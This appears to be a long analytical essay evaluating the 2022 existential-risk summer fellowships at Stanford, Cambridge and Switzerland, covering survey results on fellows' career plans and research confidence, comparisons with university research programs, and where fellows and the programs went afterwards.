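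Ten weeks was also often too short to finish a project. After the 2022 fellowship ended, Rautenbach completed his full report with further grant support, and the paper on grokking came out the following March.

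## Did a summer change fellows' skills or career plans?

At the end of the summer of 2022, fellows were about as likely to expect a career in existential risk as at the start, and about as comfortable with the idea of doing research. They still counted learning to do research among the main benefits of the program. These answers come from the joint survey, which had at most 25 people for any comparison between the start and end of the summer, so it could easily have missed a modest effect on careers.

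### Most fellows were already committed

In surveys at the start and end of the summer, fellows estimated the probability that they would spend "at least 5 years of your life" in "a job that is closely related to x-risk mitigation". The question specified five years so that fellows would think about actual working time, since "career" can mean almost anything. The average estimate was about 0.8 at the start and did not measurably rise by the end. If the fellows who answered were typical and predicted their own futures accurately, about 62 of the 78 were already heading for such work when the programs began.

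CHERI's fellows gave initial estimates about one standard deviation lower than the other fellows' and changed their minds more. Four of them lowered their estimates sharply, though the largest increase in the survey also came from a CHERI fellow. The survey raised CHERI's much smaller pool of applicants as a possible explanation for the lower starting point. Naomi Nederlof agreed this was possible but pointed out that CHERI had also deliberately taken some newcomers.

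Newcomers' estimates moved further in both directions, unsurprisingly, since newcomers have less to base them on. If CHERI had a proportional share of the 25 fellows with linked answers, it had about seven, and the four whose estimates fell sharply would be more than half of them. That is discouraging for a program hoping to win people over. But a student who learns that this work doesn't suit them has spent only eight weeks finding out, and the funders of CERI's first summer had counted such discoveries as a benefit.

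### The careers they had in mind

In the first questionnaire, fellows also had to "briefly outline the career plans/options" they were considering. They most often mentioned research roles. Many planned to do a PhD, while many others wanted to do research but had not settled on an area. The next most common options included technical AI alignment and community-building, which here means recruiting and supporting people in effective altruism or existential-risk work. SERI's fellows were less likely than the others to mention research without saying what kind.

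When a fellow mentioned several careers, the author split that fellow's vote equally among them, so someone planning a PhD followed by alignment research would have counted as half a vote for alignment. The ranking is a reasonable guide to which ideas were popular, but it probably understates how many fellows were considering alignment.

Fellows already had these plans when they arrived, so the summer could not have caused them. The final questionnaire did not repeat the question, which the author later thought was probably a mistake. The omission matters a lot to anyone interested in alignment, because a fellow who arrived intending to work on climate change and left intending to work on alignment could have put the chance of an existential-risk career at 0.8 both times. The survey would have recorded no change, although a program with several cause areas might produce exactly this kind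 of change.

Such shifts have occurred in other summer research programs. *Underrepresented Minority High School and College Students Report STEM-Pipeline Sustaining Gains*, a study of a health research program at Loma Linda University, compared students' intentions before and after the program. In one group of 38, the number planning to pursue an ordinary medical degree fell from 15 to 8, while the number planning to combine medicine with a PhD almost doubled. A survey that asked only about the chance of a career in health might have missed these changes. The study had no comparison group, so some of these students might have changed their plans anyway.

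### What would they have done instead?

The first questionnaire included the question "What would you have done if you had not been accepted into the programme?" The most common answers were an internship unrelated to effective altruism or existential risk, independent study or research, nothing career-related, and a job in effective altruism unrelated to existential risk. How much a program added depends heavily on which of these it replaced.

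For fellows who would otherwise have taken an ordinary internship, the program probably added knowledge of existential risk and contacts in the field. It may have added little general research skill or work experience, because they would have gained some of both from an internship. A summer at a technology company could even have been more useful to those who later wanted a job in industry.

Fellows who would otherwise have worked independently were already willing to spend their summer on the subject. The program gave them a mentor, contact with other fellows and, in many cases, money. Several mentioned grants from "regrantors", people authorized to give away money from the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Fellows with such a grant would have been paid either way, so the program mainly added mentoring and contact with other fellows. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022,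 so students applying in later years could not rely on these grants.

"Nothing" covered holidays, travel, rest and hobbies. These fellows presumably did far more research than they would have otherwise, so they are the easiest group for a program to claim as a success. It is less clear that the program changed their careers. Someone already 80% likely to work on existential risk could have spent the summer traveling and still started a PhD in the autumn, with a little less experience but perhaps more rest.

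Fellows who would otherwise have taken another job in effective altruism would have stayed in touch with much the same community. For them, the program changed the subject of their work and possibly the kind of work, for example from organizing events to research. That could matter a lot to someone deciding between organizing and research.

Some fellows would otherwise have gone to another existential-risk program, where their summers might have been nearly the same. In such cases, the main gain went to whoever took the place they left open in the other program, and that person was not necessarily in the survey.

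Most fellows, then, would have done something different without the programs, and for many it would have had nothing to do with existential risk. This is good evidence that the programs changed how people spent a summer, but much weaker evidence about the following five years. Asking people outright whether the summer was better than the alternative wouldn't help much either. When an earlier research fellowship in the effective altruism movement did so, 10 of its 11 participants gave it 9 or 10 out of 10 and the other gave it 8. One of its directors had concerns about relying on such impressions to judge the program's value.

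### The puzzle about research skill

Fellows' average answer to "How comfortable would you feel undertaking a significant research project?", on a scale from 1 to 10, barely changed between the start and end of the summer. A significant project meant one lasting at least a year, such as a PhD, a research master's degree or a job at a think tank. The fellow would have a mentor available but would generate many of the ideas.

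However, many fellows became slightly more comfortable while a few became much less so, and these changes offset each other in the average. The author thought those few might have had a "rude awakening" about what research is like, and worried that some fellows had struggled enough to become demotivated or burn out.

As a control, the author asked the same question about entrepreneurial projects, such as founding an organization or running a major conference. The programs did not train fellows for such projects, yet at all three programs fellows' comfort with them rose more than their comfort with research. Perhaps young people become a little more confident about everything over a summer. But fellows had started less comfortable with entrepreneurship, which left more room for improvement, so the comparison does not show that the research training failed.

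In the final questionnaire, fellows also rated from 1 to 10 how much the program had helped them develop their research skills. A 5 meant the improvement they would expect from an academic research internship of similar length. The average was 5.7, slightly above that, which is respectable for programs that were only a year or two old. But fellows who had never done an academic internship had to imagine one, and some may just have picked a number near the middle of the scale, which is 5.5.

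When the results came out, a reader asked how fellows could have learned to do research without becoming any more comfortable doing it. The reader suspected that most had already been fairly comfortable, and suggested plotting each fellow's comfort against their improvement. The survey data did not allow this, partly because of how the questions about the program's benefits were posed.

The author gave two other explanations. Fellows may have improved but also found research harder than they had expected, so their confidence stayed level while their ability rose. Or they may not have improved and only wanted to believe they had. In that case the flat comfort scores would be the more trustworthy result, and the 5.7 would reflect a low opinion of academic internships or a pessimistic guess about them.

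The first explanation seems more likely for at least some fellows, because it also accounts for the few large falls in comfort. The two questions also measured different things. A student can learn a great deal in ten weeks about reading papers and narrowing a question, and still find a year-long project just as daunting. Further analysis of fellows' own ratings could not settle this, so both the author and the reader favored an outside measure and thought mentors would be the easiest people to ask.

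Mentors would be better judges than the fellows, but some saw their fellow for only an hour a week, and few people like to report that someone they taught learned nothing. CERI could have built a better test from its application essays. Fellows could have written a similar essay in the last week, and assessors could have compared the two without knowing which came first.

### What fellows valued most

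Asked to choose the most valuable parts of the programme from a list, fellows most often picked networking, learning to do research, and becoming a stronger candidate for academic jobs. Few thought they had become more attractive to industry. That could be a disadvantage for someone hoping to do alignment research at an AI company, although the contacts might make up for it.

The author again divided each fellow's vote equally among their choices, so a fellow who ticked five boxes gave each a fifth of a vote, even if one contact had been worth more than everything else combined. Another reader suggested asking fellows what percentage of the value came from each part, and the author agreed that something like this would have been better. The answer would matter to organizers, who could run many short retreats for the price of one summer program and reach far more people. Retreats could replace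 the program if most of the value came from networking, but they would be a poor substitute if it came from doing research under supervision.

### Could the survey have missed an effect on careers?

A ceiling effect may be one reason the career estimates did not rise, according to the survey report. A probability cannot exceed 1, so an average of 0.8 could have risen by at most 0.2, or about 16 additional careers across the 78 fellows. A similar problem affected a question about critical thinking, where some fellows said they had not improved, mostly because they were already so good at it.

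If fellows' estimates were accurate, the ceiling also limited how many of them any program could have persuaded, because most did not need persuading. But students may well overestimate how likely they are to follow their plans. Suppose someone who said 0.8 really had a 50% chance of such a career. A good summer could raise that chance to 60% without changing their answer.

Fellows gave their first estimate after winning a place, and for some the acceptance itself may have made the career seem more realistic. The 0.8 already included any such boost. Some fellows might also have drifted away from the field if they had spent the summer in an ordinary internship, and for them an unchanged estimate would be a success. But if disillusioned fellows skipped the last questionnaire, the true average could have fallen.

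With 25 people, random differences in how individuals change can also hide a real average effect. The size of the effect that could be hidden depends on how much those changes vary. A standard deviation of 0.2 is a reasonable assumption, though it doesn't come from the survey. It would mean that roughly two-thirds of fellows changed their estimate by less than 0.2 in either direction.

The standard error of the average change is then 0.2 divided by the square root of 25, or 0.04. The 95% margin is about twice that, or 0.08. If the survey found no average change, the true change could plausibly have been anywhere from a fall of 0.08 to a rise of 0.08. For a group of 78 fellows, a rise of 0.08 would mean about six more people spending at least five years on existential risk.

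| Assumed standard deviation of individual change | 95% margin for 25 people | Equivalent careers among 78 fellows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 6 |
| 0.3 | 0.12 | 9 |

Even if the true rise had been 0.08, the survey would have had only about a 50% chance of detecting it. The true rise would have needed to be about 0.11, or nearly nine careers, for an 80% chance of detection.

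The calculation allows for six careers gained or six lost, and the survey gives no reason to prefer either possibility. The three programs' stipends that summer came to about $543,000, so six extra careers would have cost around $90,000 each in stipends, plus housing, staff and mentors. Many funders would happily pay that for five years or more of someone's work on a problem they considered urgent. A rise of 0.15 in the average, equivalent to about 12 careers, would very probably have shown up in the survey.

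### The contrary report from Chicago

The organizer of another fellowship that summer, the Chicago School of Existential Risk, reported quite different results. The program offered undergraduates and graduate students 12 weeks of full-time, in-person research on AI and biosecurity, and most of its 2022 fellows were newcomers. According to the organizer, fellows who had not known about existential risk came to see work on it as dramatically more important, and many wrote that they intended to work on related topics, which they had not said when asked the same question earlier.

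A CERI organizer, replying for the program, suggested that heavy competition for places had favored people who were already involved, and that the two programs had different ideas about how to do good. The organizer also thought the events and the kinds of projects might have affected the results. Selection is a convincing explanation for much of the difference, since a student who has never heard of existential risk is very unlikely to start with a 0.8 chance of a career in it.

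The Chicago report is weaker evidence than it sounds. The organizer gave no figures for the changes, and the program used its own questionnaire because it had started before the organizer heard about the joint survey. Fellows who knew nothing about the subject could hardly become less familiar with it. An intention to work on "related topics" is also a much smaller commitment than five years in a job, and enthusiasm at the end of an absorbing summer may fade. CHERI took newcomers too, and several of its fellows became less interested, so inexperienced fellows can evidently change their minds in either direction.

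Open Philanthropy, at least, continued to support the Chicago program. According to Good Ventures' *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program* (2023), it first supported the program in June 2022 and recommended another $285,000 in May 2023, after the program had been renamed.

### Evidence from comparable research summers

Universities have run summer research programs for undergraduates for much longer, and some have evaluated them with far more students. *Increasing STEM Skills, Knowledge and Interest Among Diverse Students* covers a nine-week biomedical program at the University of California, San Francisco. Across eight cohorts and 315 students, self-rated research abilities and readiness for a research career rose significantly. Comfort scores in the joint survey were flat, but a sample of 315 has a margin of error about three and a half times smaller than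 one of 25, so the San Francisco researchers could detect much smaller changes. Neither survey had a comparison group.

Studies with a comparison group are more useful. *Making a difference in science education for underrepresented students* (2010) matched students in structured undergraduate research programs with similar students outside them. Program students were significantly more likely to say they intended to do graduate study in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM). But matching can only account for differences that researchers have measured, and it is hard to measure how much someone already wanted to be a scientist.

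*Bruins-in-Genomics* (Coller, Beggs and colleagues, 2022) came closer to the question the fellowships faced. It compared students from an eight-to-ten-week computational biology program at the University of California, Los Angeles, with students who had won a place but turned it down. Of the participants who had graduated and whom the researchers could trace, 43 of 92 (47%) had entered a PhD program, compared with 20 of 58 (34%) among those who declined. The difference is 12 percentage points before rounding, with a 95% margin of about 16 points. Even with 150 people and an outcome as concrete as PhD entry, the study could not rule out that the program had no effect overall.

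The result was clearer for women. Of the 50 who took part, 29 entered a PhD, compared with 8 of the 32 who declined. Among the other students, participants were less likely to enter a PhD (14 of 42) than those who declined (12 of 26). A summer of research seems unlikely to put men off doctorates, so some of this pattern may be due to chance or to differences in why people declined. Coller and colleagues acknowledged that women and men might turn down places for different reasons, and that some of those who declined may have had a similar experience at another program.

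Their study also shows why it is risky to take participants' word for a program's influence. In a separate survey, 46 of the 70 former students who responded, about two-thirds, said the program had inspired them to go to graduate school. That share is far larger than the 12-point difference in PhDs or the 16-point difference in graduate study of any kind. The students may have been sincere, since a program can inspire someone who would have gone anyway.

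Randomized trials avoid most of these problems, but the best available example involved younger students. In *Diversifying the STEM Pipeline* (2022), Cohodes, Ho and Robles used a lottery to assign high-school students to summer programs at an elite technical university or to a control group. The most intensive program lasted six weeks and increased the share of students who graduated with a STEM degree within four years by 33%, so a single summer can have a lasting effect on what people do.

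However, those programs probably worked in a way that SERI, CERI and CHERI could not. The programs came just before students applied to college and led more of them to attend highly ranked institutions, which accounted for the whole increase in graduation and part of the increase in STEM degrees. Most fellows in the existential-risk programs had already chosen a university, and many had chosen a career. CERI could have run a similar lottery among its strongest applicants, but it would have needed several summers to get enough participants for a clear result.

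## Where did the fellows and the programs go afterwards?

By 2025 or 2026, at least seven of the 21 fellows on CERI's 2022 symposium list were working on risks from AI. Four of the seven had spent their summer in Cambridge on a different subject. There is much less information about the other 14, and almost none about the fellows of the Stanford and Swiss programs. The Cambridge and Swiss programs also moved toward AI and eventually dropped their other subjects, while Stanford's still covers all existential risks.

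### The fellows with AI projects

Tracing everyone who had an AI project gives a better picture of careers than picking out success stories. Eight of CERI's 2022 fellows had AI projects: the six in its AI section, plus Jim Buhler and Peter Rautenbach from other streams. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) listed between two and four AI projects in 2021 but gave only their titles. Only one author can be identified, Sage Bergerson, who wrote the review of inverse reinforcement learning.

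| Work in 2025–2026 | CERI 2022 (8 fellows) | SERI 2021 (2–4 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment or other technical AI safety | 2 | 0 |
| AI governance | 1 | 0 |
| Other existential-risk work | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 0 | 0 |
| Not traced | 5 | All |

The most detailed record is for Alexander Davies, who studied how neural networks generalize and now goes by Xander. He joined the founding team of the UK government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and set up its adversarial machine-learning team, according to *Xander Davies*, a profile by OATML, his research group at Oxford. He began a PhD at Oxford in 2024. MATS's *Xander Davies* adds that he leads the institute's red-teaming group, which attacks the safeguards of the most advanced AI systems to find their weaknesses. Much of this work aims to stop people from misusing AI, so it only loosely fits a narrow definition of alignment.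 Davies also founded and led a student AI safety team at Harvard, so Cambridge was at most one of several influences on him.

The second person in the technical row is Pranav Gade. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* lists his employer as Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, but not his job there.

Catherine Brewer had just finished her first year at Oxford when the fellowship began. The following summer Brewer researched rapid changes in US regulation as a fellow at GovAI, then joined a training course in machine learning for alignment and ran the governance team of Oxford's student AI safety group. Brewer now works at Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker (then called Open Philanthropy) that paid for CERI's 2022 program. Coefficient Giving funds work on other risks as well as AI, but ERA includes Brewer among alumni working on advanced AI.

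The five CERI fellows in the last row are Buhler, Rautenbach, Tim Farrelly, Somsubhro Bagchi and Yilin Huang. Nobody has searched for them systematically, so their place in the table doesn't mean they left the field. Between three and all eight of the CERI fellows could be working on AI. Bergerson posted the Stanford review on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, in September 2021, but no record of Bergerson's later career has turned up.

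### Fellows who moved into AI

The other 13 fellows on the symposium list worked on risks other than AI, though Nathan Barnard's project on nuclear deterrence may have involved AI. Four of the 13 clearly went on to work on AI, and a fifth did so at least partly.

| Fellow | Subject in 2022 | Later work on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Moritz von Knebel | Future generations in politics | Institute for Law & AI; AI policy fellowship |
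| Oscar Delaney | Screening of DNA orders | Institute for AI Policy and Strategy |
| Hamza Tariq Chaudhry | Governance of biological risks | Future of Life Institute |
| Carson Ezell | Space governance | Research on risks from multiple AI systems |
| Sarah Weiler | Overview of nuclear risk | Reading list on China and AI |

Von Knebel returned to Cambridge in 2023 to manage the program's AI governance research. In 2024, he wrote that he had changed his focus "somewhat radically" over the previous 12 months. Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, later listed him in the first cohort of its AI policy fellowship (Mila, 2025).

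*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, has more than 40 authors, including Ezell, so it is hard to know how much he contributed. ERA gives his affiliation as Harvard but, as with Gade, does not describe his role.

Weiler's case is more ambiguous. A year after the fellowship she was a data scientist at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, working on early warning of conflicts. A Sarah Weiler later helped compile the *China x AI Reference List* (Wagner, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). This is very probably the same person, since she had focused on China in her master's degree, but helping with a reading list does not necessarily mean she changed careers.

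Other fellows may have made the same move. In 2024 a former CERI fellow commented that 75% of the 2022 fellows in one non-AI stream had jobs or PhD offers related to existential risk from AI. The commenter did not name the stream, but it may have been nuclear risk, which had four fellows on the symposium list. In that case, 75% would be three people.

All this happened while AI was attracting far more attention and money. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, almost three months after CERI's summer ended, and the same commenter thought junior people could find jobs in AI safety and governance much more easily than in other existential-risk work. Someone with general research skills and an interest in catastrophic risk might well have moved into AI without the ten-week Cambridge fellowship. But the fellowship could still have made the move easier, because fellows working on pandemics or nuclear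 war shared an office and a college with people already working on AI.

The organizers' later careers are harder to trace. Nandini Shiralkar, who founded CERI's fellowship, was still directing it in 2023, the year before it narrowed to AI. Some of SERI's organizers went on to start a mentorship program in AI alignment. No comparable record exists for the people who ran CHERI.

### Why the visible careers are a biased sample

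ERA lists 27 alumni on its outcomes page, including all seven of the CERI fellows who are clearly working on AI. It chose the 27 because they were working on risks from advanced AI, so the page excludes fellows who went into other fields, such as medicine, banking or nuclear policy. The page is good evidence that particular people work on AI, but it can't be used to work out what share of fellows do.

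The 2022 cohort seems well represented. It supplied 26% of the names but only about 12% of the more than 200 people ERA says it has supported. But earlier fellows have had longer to find jobs. *Announcing ERA* reported that more than 60% of the 2022 fellows were undergraduates, so many would have been finishing their degrees in 2023 or 2024.

Some of ERA's details are also out of date or wrong. It places Claire Dennis, a 2023 fellow, at Microsoft in one part of the page and at GovAI in another. It attributes a testimonial about senior researchers' willingness to help to someone who took part in 2022 and 2024, but Trinity College, Cambridge had already published nearly identical words in 2023 and attributed them to Ram Eirik Glomseth, a fellow that summer. ERA's *About the Fellowship* describes Ezell as a 2024 fellow. He was certainly in the 2022 cohort, though he may have taken part twice.

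Even a complete list of the fellows' later jobs would be weak evidence of what the summer caused. In the joint survey, fellows arrived thinking, on average, that they had about an 80% chance of working on existential risk for at least five years. If that held for the 21 people on CERI's symposium list, about 17 would be on course for such careers without the program, so finding 17 of them in the field today would not be evidence that it had an effect.

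### Estimates of how many stayed

In 2023 ERA's team guessed that roughly 80% of earlier fellows were still doing something relevant to existential risk, and that about 60% were doing research on it directly. The team based this on personal contact and quick web searches, and most of the alumni were still studying at the time. ERA also said it was evaluating its impact in-house and might publish the results, but no published evaluation has been found.

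Clay's later, larger study, *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, drew on 647 profiles from nine AI safety and governance fellowships, including 84 from ERA and 67 from Pivotal, CHERI's successor. He estimated that around 80% of all the alumni were still working in AI safety. When readers were surprised that the figure was so high, Clay told them it was a rough indication that he had produced quickly, without a formal definition of working in AI safety.

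The 80% figure probably overstates retention among all former fellows. Clay found people through LinkedIn, where someone who has left AI safety has less reason to mention a short fellowship in it than someone who stayed. He also did not report separate figures for ERA or Pivotal, or for people who took part when the programs still covered other risks.

Clay had firmer figures on what fellows did between programs. Of ERA's 84 alumni, 17 (20%) did another fellowship afterwards, nearly twice the overall rate of 11%. Thirteen people had moved between ERA and GovAI, in either direction, and six between ERA and MATS, the alignment program that grew out of SERI. Brewer's path from Cambridge to GovAI was evidently common. Clay thought a second fellowship seemed inefficient. One reader replied that some people might reasonably need six months of funding and mentoring to change careers instead of three,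 which is a fair point, particularly for students who still had a degree to finish.

Another reader asked how many fellows had joined the companies building the most advanced AI, and whether they worked on safety there. Clay estimated that about 30 people, or 4.5%, had joined, excluding those explicitly on safety teams. Someone worried about these companies might consider such careers harmful, so a fellowship that leads people into the AI industry has not necessarily reduced the risk.

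### What former fellows said about it

Weiler gave the most specific account from the 2022 cohort. After her project, staff from CSER and from ALLFED, a charity that studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe, asked her to join a project on reducing nuclear risk. She told ERA that this would have been very unlikely without the fellowship, and that the ten weeks had influenced how she thought about research and ethics. This is better evidence than general praise because she named a specific result of the program, although it concerned nuclear weapons and not AI.

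Brewer most valued the other fellows, and thought conversations and informal reading groups were as educational as the formal events. Ezell praised the freedom to explore his own ideas with plenty of support and little bureaucracy.

Iyngkarran Kumar, a fellow in 2023, made the strongest claim about a career in AI. He thought it highly likely that he would not have had his next job without the fellowship. But he had already spent most of two years learning about existential risk from AI, so the fellowship seems to have helped him find a position rather than persuaded him to look for one. Charlie Harrison, from the same cohort, thought a career in existential risk had become much more viable for him, but did not know whether he would stay in the area.

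ERA chose whom to quote, and the testimonials on its website are especially selective because it used them to attract applicants. CERI's mentors at CSER wrote that it had been a pleasure to work with the fellows, but they wrote mostly about the projects. No employer's assessment of a former fellow has been found.

### From CERI to ERA

CERI did not immediately commit to another summer. In September 2022 Aldred wrote that the organizers were evaluating its impact and considering their long-term strategy. Less than three months later, Shiralkar announced that ERA, a new nonprofit project, would take over the fellowship and that CERI would go back to being a student group at the university.

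The split separated CERI's introductory course, which students could run by themselves, from the fellowship, which also relied on full-time staff. Shiralkar wanted a new name partly because people confused CERI with SERI, CHERI and BERI, and partly so that the program could one day run outside Cambridge. Chris Leong, a reader of the announcement, thought it was a mistake to give up the prestige of the Cambridge name. Shiralkar replied that the summer program would still be called the ERA Cambridge Fellowship. Leong became an ERA fellow in 2025.

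ERA's first summer, in 2023, closely resembled CERI's last. ERA invited applications on any existential risk, housed the fellows and paid them £600 a week, slightly more than CERI's £560. Its program was two weeks shorter than CERI's. More than 600 people applied, and 31 got places. Including the ten fellows in 2021 and 24 in 2022, the total over three summers was 65. Two members of the 2022 cohort, von Knebel and Gideon Futerman, joined the staff.

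### The argument over dropping everything but AI

In 2024 ERA accepted only projects on AI safety and governance, and suggested that people interested in other risks apply to the University of Chicago instead. Von Knebel publicly asked what had changed, given that AI had already been advancing quickly in 2023.

ERA gave two main reasons. Cambridge had exceptional AI researchers who could act as mentors, including those at its engineering department and at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. More importantly, ERA said, its AI alumni had been especially successful, noting that four of the six people in its published profiles had continued with AI safety projects.

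This was weak evidence, since ERA itself had warned against treating those six as representative. Von Knebel had other objections. He recalled that the AI fellows had been considerably more senior on average, some with several years of work experience, and that there had been more of them and more AI jobs to apply for. He was proud of what the fellows he managed had done, but did not think their careers justified the decision. He was also unconvinced by the argument about Cambridge's researchers, because most of them had been there all along.

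A second former fellow, who had managed ERA's climate research, agreed that the comparison was unfair. The program had taken only seven climate fellows, five of them in 2023, and only three of those five had been free to take a job for more than three months. The former manager also thought that Cambridge's real advantage was bringing together people working on different risks, and that London might be better for a program devoted to AI governance.

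The former manager saw a stronger argument for the change, which was that AI had more jobs for junior people. But a fellow who got one of those jobs might only have beaten a slightly weaker candidate, or might have found similar work without ERA. The manager knew of rejected applicants who had more or less done so. Fellows in other areas were often less involved in existential risk beforehand, so the program might have changed their careers more. On balance the manager thought the argument favored AI, but was far from sure.

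The number of jobs is a good reason to expect more visible careers from an AI program, but it is still unclear how many extra people such a program brings into the field. The 2022 cohort also complicates ERA's case, because at least four of its members moved into AI after working on something else. A broad program could evidently lead people into AI too, at least while the field was growing fast.

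ERA has since grown much larger. Open Philanthropy's *ERA AI Fellowships 2025* (2025) records a grant of £1,876,458, about $2.3 million, for two fellowships and a conference on technical AI governance. CERI's 2022 grant was about $510,000. By 2026, ERA was running at least five programs a year, according to ERA's *Careers*. One is a fellowship on the overlap between AI and biosecurity, which brings back biological risks in a narrower form.

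Most of the extra AI places went to subjects other than alignment. ERA's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* lists nine of 30 people (30%) under technical AI safety, and *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* lists seven of 24 (29%), compared with three of 21 (14%) in 2022. The share working on alignment could be somewhat higher, because ERA's "technical governance" stream included a test for hidden goals in AI systems. Even so, most of the fellows in a program entirely about AI worked on how to govern it.

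The fellows had also changed. In 2025 and 2026 they still included undergraduates, but also a former US diplomat, a lawyer with experience of criminal prosecution and an analytics manager who had spent 13 years at Meta. ERA's next main fellowship will run for ten weeks from January 2027 instead of in the summer, with three streams, all on AI.

### CHERI leaves Switzerland

CHERI's 2023 program in Geneva favored governance projects. In the first stage of selection, CHERI asked applicants to spend 60 to 90 minutes on small tasks. Some of the program's participants also joined ERA's talks that summer.

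When ERA dropped risks other than AI in 2024, one of its former staff suggested CHERI as an alternative, believing that it planned to run again. But CHERI was by then becoming Pivotal Research, the London program that accepted only AI-related projects by 2025. By the summer of 2025, two of the three programs had stopped funding work on nuclear war or climate change unless it related to AI. There is no public list of CHERI's fellows from 2021 and 2022, so their careers can't be followed as those of CERI's fellows can.

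### Stanford stays broad

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) kept all its cause areas, but in 2025 its *SERI Summer Fellowship* was again open only to Stanford students, as in 2020. In 2026 fellows also had to work full-time on campus.

Fellows still worked with a mentor for ten weeks, and they had to present a poster at the end. The stipend had risen only from $7,500 to $8,000, a cut after inflation. Stanford's funding website showed 164 active applications for 2026, about half the number SERI received in 2022, when anyone could apply. The number of places is unknown.

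The most specialized offshoot of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) was the ML Alignment Theory Scholars program (MATS). SERI began it with a six-week trial in which the researcher Evan Hubinger mentored every participant. Like the summer programs, MATS combined funding, mentoring and a community, but it was only for people working on alignment. Davies is now one of its mentors.
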